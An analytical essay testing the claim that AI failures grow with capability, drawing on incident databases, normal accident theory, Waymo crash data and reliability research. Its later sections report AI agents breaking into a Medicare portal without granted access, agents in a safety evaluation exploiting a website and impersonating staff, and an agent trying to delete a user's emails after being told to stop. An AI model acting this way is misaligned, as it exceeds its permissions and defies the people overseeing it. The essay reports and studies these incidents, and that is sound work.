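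CSET's *AI Accidents* similarly warns that the potential harm from accidents will grow as machine learning becomes part of cars, power plants, hospitals and weapons. Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are already growing, even as incidents per use fall. Their example for 2022 is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company in Minnesota was suing Google, alleging that false statements from its AI search feature had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. These examples are selective too, so they share some of the weakness of Yampolskiy's timeline.

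The damage a system can do may depend more on what people connect it to than on how capable it is. The early warning system of 1983 was primitive by today's standards, but its false alarm could have contributed to a nuclear war. A far more capable system that writes birthday poems can't do nearly as much damage. The false alarm is on Yampolskiy's own list, and it is a counterexample to his claim that accidents are always proportionate to capability. He illustrated that claim with a program that loses at noughts and crosses and a spell checker that misspells words, but in both cases the stakes happen to be as low as the capability.

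A safer claim is that capability raises the most harm a system could do. In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy thought that AI could do harm only with the power that people put directly in its control. But the agent that broke into the Medicare portal in 2026 gained access that nobody had given it. Capability matters more directly for systems like that, because a more capable agent can reach more things that its makers never meant to connect it to.

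### Must general AI inherit every failure?

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker describe AGI as a superset of all narrow AIs and conclude that it will have a superset of their failures. They also expect further failures when the failures of narrow AIs combine, and "super-failures" that no narrow system could have.

The conclusion about inherited failures doesn't follow, because a system that can attempt every task can fail at every task without failing in the same ways as the narrow systems. The assistant of 2011 mistook a request for an ambulance for an instruction to call its user Ambulance. A system with a broader understanding of language and emergencies is less likely to do this.

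Yampolskiy has a better argument that general systems will fail in new ways. He said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that the makers of a flight-booking tool can think of the likely mistakes in advance, such as booking a flight that leaves after the date the traveller needs to arrive, and test for them. Nobody can write a similar list for a system that does original physics, because nobody knows what it will invent. This makes failures harder to find before release, though we can't tell from this how many there will be.

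There is some evidence that reliability lags behind capability. The February 2026 paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* examined models from 24 months of development and reported only small overall improvements in reliability, with moderate gains on one set of test tasks and barely any on another.

One sign of unreliability is a large gap between an agent's chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts and its chance of succeeding every time. For example, an agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but has only a 59 per cent chance of succeeding in all five. It could look very capable in a demonstration and still be unsuitable for running a payroll.

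These results are evidence against the view that greater capability will fix reliability by itself. They don't show that more capable systems fail more often, because reliability still improved slightly. They also predate the models released later in 2026.

### Normal accidents

Scott and Yampolskiy also appeal to normal accident theory. Charles Perrow, who set it out in 1984, blamed accidents on complexity, which keeps operators from understanding what is happening, and tight coupling, which spreads trouble quickly between parts. Fixing both at once is difficult because, as Williams and Yampolskiy explain, decentralising an organisation loosens the coupling but adds complexity, and centralising it does the reverse.

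Scott and Yampolskiy quote Matthijs Maas, who applied the theory to AI and warned of a "flash war", in which competing systems unexpectedly escalate a conflict, much as trading algorithms escalated the flash crash. The fear is reasonable, but it concerns complexity and coupling more than capability. Fairly simple trading programs can cause a crash if they react to one another faster than people can intervene. A much more capable model that drafts letters for someone to check is less likely to start a chain of failures.

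A rival view, high reliability theory, is based on organisations that have run dangerous systems for long periods without a major accident. These organisations use backups, train constantly, and let operators make quick decisions while everyone shares the same safety goals. Williams and Yampolskiy think both theories can be right at different times. A good safety record makes people complacent, their habits drift from the written procedures, and then an unusual event catches them unprepared.

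If an AI rarely fails, people may stop watching it closely, and its rare failures may then do more damage. This gives the claim that failures grow with capability some support that the timeline doesn't.

The theory also helped motivate Scott and Yampolskiy's chart of five future scenarios, listed in the order they expect them. Because they estimated the severity and scale of each scenario themselves, the chart can illustrate the growth thesis but can't support it. One scenario, job losses from automation, also isn't a failure in the usual sense, because an AI that takes over someone's job is doing what its makers wanted.

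### When one failure is enough

Yampolskiy has a strong reply to most of these objections: a falling failure rate is little comfort if a single failure is irreversible. The 2016 paper already contrasts ordinary security, where people get another chance after a breach, with AGI, where "you only have one chance to succeed". In 2024 he pointed out that humanity can't be replaced the way a credit card can after an account is hacked.

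In September 2026, Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification podcast that controlling superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine", one that never makes a mistake even if it keeps improving itself or someone hacks it. He considers this as impossible as perpetual motion. In 2016 he saw no conceivable way to make a ban on AGI work, but in the 2026 interview he called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence.

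For irreversible failures, the total number of failures matters more than the failure rate. Suppose one failure in every 1,000 is irreversible. In the earlier example, the old system's 10 failures carry about a 1 per cent chance of disaster. The new system is a hundred times more reliable, but its 100 failures carry about a 9.5 per cent chance.

But we can't estimate from the timeline what share of failures would be irreversible, because none of the failures on it was a catastrophe for humanity. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker treat AGI safety as binary: people either have a controlled superintelligence or they don't. But by their own account, AGI would also have the minor failures of narrow AI, and a failure such as telling an unfunny joke would not be catastrophic. The danger depends on how likely a failure of control is, and they need a separate argument to establish that likelihood.

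The argument also depends on whether smaller failures would give people enough warning. Yampolskiy doubts they would. He told Fridman that accidents work like vaccines, because people see that an accident killed 12 people, decide it's not a big deal and carry on. That may be true of the public and politicians, but engineers can still learn from an accident that doesn't stop their work.

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, cite Yampolskiy's prediction but expect the growth to stop eventually. They estimate that the probability and seriousness of failures will peak after the first self-improving AI appears and before one AI, or a group of them, gains global power. They then expect a decline, because they think an AI that powerful is unlikely to break down. They have no data for this curve. It's also not very reassuring,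 because the decline begins only once AI has taken over, and an AI with the wrong goals could do great harm without breaking down.

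## What incident records show up to 2026

None of Yampolskiy's lists goes past 2018. Since then, two public databases have collected AI incidents on a much larger scale, allowing a rough test of the growth thesis. Both record harm and near-harm rather than failures, so they include fraud committed with software that works as intended and omit harmless malfunctions.

### How the databases collect cases

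The AI Incident Database opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part in the event. They merge reports of the same event into a single incident. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), praises the quality of these records but notes that the editors add cases slowly and that the coverage leans toward English-language media and highly visible incidents.

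The database shares some cases with Yampolskiy's timeline, including the shop robot at the end of his 2018 version, so the two aren't fully independent. But his lists are too short and too old for the overlap to explain any growth after 2018.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor instead. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the system draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and analyses about 1,000 AI-related events. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. The OECD puts the daily total at about 10 in one place and 30 in another. It introduced this method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older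 cases to match, so comparisons across that date are shaky.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines harm very broadly. In its entries for 10 November 2026, the airline Qantas cutting 850 jobs while outsourcing work and adopting AI counts as an incident, and Microsoft lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre parts counts as a hazard. Neither is an AI failure in any sense that Yampolskiy used.

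### More incidents, and more ways to notice them

According to Stanford HAI, the AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly figure up to then.

There is no full-year count for 2026 yet, but the AI Incident Database numbers its incidents in order, so the numbers show how fast its editors add them. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 101 new entries for August to October 2025. Atherton's next roundup (2026) listed 108, and the one for May to July 2026 listed 148. By mid-November 2026, the database had reached Incident 1828, adding another 210 in about three and a half months. That is about 60 a month, up from about 34 a month in August to October 2025.

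These figures count incidents by when the editors added them, which can be years after they happened. The 148 entries from May to July include an alleged wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, warns that clusters of cases partly reflect what the editors chose to research. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed fake election videos there and worked backward through the local news.

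Atherton also thinks that part of the rise comes from closer media scrutiny of AI, Booth reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a database as a funnel with six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its scope. Dramatic harm to an English-speaking individual who complains loudly is likely to get through, while slow harm to a whole population is unlikely to.

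Because the filters' pass rates multiply, small changes in attention can greatly change the number of recorded incidents. If half of the incidents reaching each of the six filters pass it, 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent, reach the database. If the pass rate at each filter rises to 60 per cent, about 4.7 per cent reach it, and the count triples even though AI is doing no more harm.

Comparing incidents with all news about AI is one way to allow for changes in media attention. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation of the OECD data, reported that the number of incidents had grown while their share of AI-related events stayed stable. By November 2026, the OECD was reporting that the share had fallen. This suggests that much of the growth in the count reflects growth in coverage. The fall in share doesn't show that AI has become safer, because a large increase in articles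 about stock prices would also lower it.

A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey does not rely on news reports. In both 2024 and 2025, 8 per cent of organisations reported any AI incidents. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. So incidents seem to have become more numerous at the affected organisations, but not more widespread. The survey left out China and depends on companies noticing and admitting their incidents.

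### Incidents compared with use

Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent from 2023 to 2025. The estimate combines several sources, and some of the individual comparisons give quite different results.

| Comparison | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined indices, 2023–2025 | 3.8-fold | 19-fold | −80% |
| AI Incident Database cases against business spending on AI models, 2023–2025 | About 2-fold | 25-fold | −91% |
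| Lawsuits against the same spending, 2023–2025 | About 3-fold | 25-fold | −88% |
| OpenAI's content moderation against ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | 5.1-fold | 5.8-fold | −12% |

Trout and colleagues recalculated the combined result 45 times, leaving out one or two sources each time, and the rate fell in 44 of the recalculations. But each source has its own biases. They suspect that the media increasingly ignore routine incidents, which would make the rate based on the AI Incident Database appear to fall faster than it did.

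The two OpenAI figures are the most comparable, because they come from one company, and they show hardly any improvement. They have the opposite bias, since a company that searches harder for abuse finds more of it, and they include harm that OpenAI prevented. They also cover only one year. The rate has probably fallen, but there is little reason to trust the 80 per cent figure.

### Are incidents getting worse?

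The MIT AI Incident Tracker is meant to measure severity, which Scott and Yampolskiy's codes leave out. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how it works. A language model summarises the AI Incident Database's reports on each incident and identifies the harms. In a separate step, the model rates the severity of harm in each of 10 categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy. For this step it receives only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings.

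Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) then compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on 10 incidents. The two experts' agreement with each other on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models agreed at least that well with the ratings the experts settled on after discussion. That is a low standard, and any trend in severity therefore rests on judgements about which experts often disagree.

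Subject to that warning, the number of serious incidents has clearly grown. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories*, which uses an older version of the tracker, reports that the number of incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories rose every year from 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024.

The tracker's summary doesn't give serious incidents as a share of all incidents. Booth puts the growth in all reported incidents at 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. If the total rose by half in the year that serious incidents almost doubled, the serious share rose by up to a third. This rough calculation combines two sources, but it fits the second half of Yampolskiy's prediction.

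The rise in recorded severity may also be an effect of reporting. If editors and journalists lose interest in minor incidents as these become routine, the average recorded incident gets worse even if the average real one doesn't. The change also varies by type of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reports that harm from toxic and malicious content has become more severe over seven years, while only one incident has ever caused direct environmental harm rated above "negligible".

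### Fewer malfunctions, more fraud

Yampolskiy drew his thesis from malfunctions, which make up a shrinking share of recorded incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share attributed to AI that lacked capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. The share that someone caused intentionally rose every year, as did the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all reported incidents. A language model classified these incidents from voluntary reports, so small differences between years mean little, but the overall shift is large.

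Booth reports that incidents involving malicious users have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. The 148 newest cases, which Atherton listed for May to July 2026, look similar. Of these, 76 fall into four groups that consist mostly of fakes and impersonation: scams, political influence, sexual images, and other misuse of people's identities. Only 18 involve robots, vehicles or other systems in the physical world.

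The number of malfunctions can grow even as their share of incidents falls. If malfunctions went from half of 90 incidents in one year to a quarter of 362 in a later year, their number would double, from 45 to about 90. So the tracker's results show only that deliberate misuse is growing faster, not that malfunctions are becoming rarer.

This is a problem for the evidence behind the growth thesis, but less of one for the prediction itself. A deepfake generator that produces a convincing fake hasn't failed, so Yampolskiy's timeline would exclude it. But his 2016 prediction also covered malevolent incidents, and that part now has the best support, although he had no data for it.

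Capability also plays a more obvious role here than in malfunctions. Booth notes that deepfake incidents increased as deepfakes rapidly became more realistic and easier to make. A poor fake fools few people, so a generator does more harm as it gets better at its task. But price and ease of use also matter, and the databases don't show how much of the increase came from each factor.

### Crashes per mile

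Driverless cars are the best place to look for a true failure rate, because companies know how far their cars have driven. The AI Incident Database can't provide that rate. Its additions for May to July 2026 include six incidents with cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, but it's impossible to tell whether six is high or low without knowing how many miles the cars drove.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025) calculated the crash rate of the company's driverless cars in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They divided the crashes that Waymo must report to the US road safety regulator by the miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. They then compared this rate with crash rates for human drivers, matched to the same cities, types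 of road and types of vehicle.

Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than the human drivers they were compared with. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the injury-crash rate was 96 per cent lower (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo.

The mandatory reports make this stronger evidence than a count of news stories, although Waymo has an obvious interest in the result. It also counts against the idea that handing a dangerous task to an AI must make the task more dangerous. But the study compares Waymo's cars with human drivers, so it can't show whether newer versions of the software crash less than older ones, which would be a more direct test of the growth thesis. And 56.7 million miles is too few to compare death rates reliably, since American drivers have only slightly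 more than one fatality per 100 million miles.

Some failures don't appear in crash rates. In one of the six incidents, a Waymo car reportedly obstructed an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, and in others, cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways. A human driver might do either, but a fleet running the same software can repeat a mistake in every city where it operates.

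### Failures that need a capable system

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving. This kind of failure hardly existed when Yampolskiy compiled his lists, because an agent has to be good at finding weaknesses to get around a security barrier. The chatbot Tay, for example, could offend people but lacked the ability to break into the Medicare portal.

Other developers' agents have caused similar trouble. In mid-November, the newest case in the AI Incident Database involved agents that the testing firm Trajectory Labs was running in a safety evaluation. The agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. In February, an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director of AI alignment at Meta, who had told it to stop.

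These cases are good evidence that capability makes new failures possible. They don't show how common such failures are, because nobody has published how many tasks the agents carried out. The figure of 19 also depends on what OpenAI detected and decided to disclose, so a more secretive company with worse agents could report none.

Experiments avoid the reporting problem by giving the same tasks to models of different capability. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3, a family of language models that share a design but differ in size. When asked the same questions many times, larger models made fewer errors, and improvement was fastest on the hardest questions. The failure rate on a fixed set of tasks therefore fell as capability rose, the opposite of what the growth thesis would predict if "frequency" means a rate.

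They also looked at what kind of errors remained. They split each model's error into bias, which is a consistent tendency toward the same wrong answer, and variance, which is inconsistency between attempts:

error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It can rise even as the model improves. If error falls from 40 to 20 points while variance stays at 10, error-incoherence rises from 25 to 50 per cent. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

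Inconsistency makes failures harder to anticipate, and it can increase as a system improves. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* includes a score for how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. If *p* is the agent's success rate, the score is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time scores 0.64. So an agent that improves from always failing to usually succeeding becomes less predictable along the way, and this may be when people first start to rely on it.

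Hägele and colleagues also found that models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The Medicare agent doesn't fit that description well, because it kept looking for one answer after several attempts had failed. However, they tested models from 2025, mostly on exam questions and coding problems, which give a model little opportunity to persist in that way.
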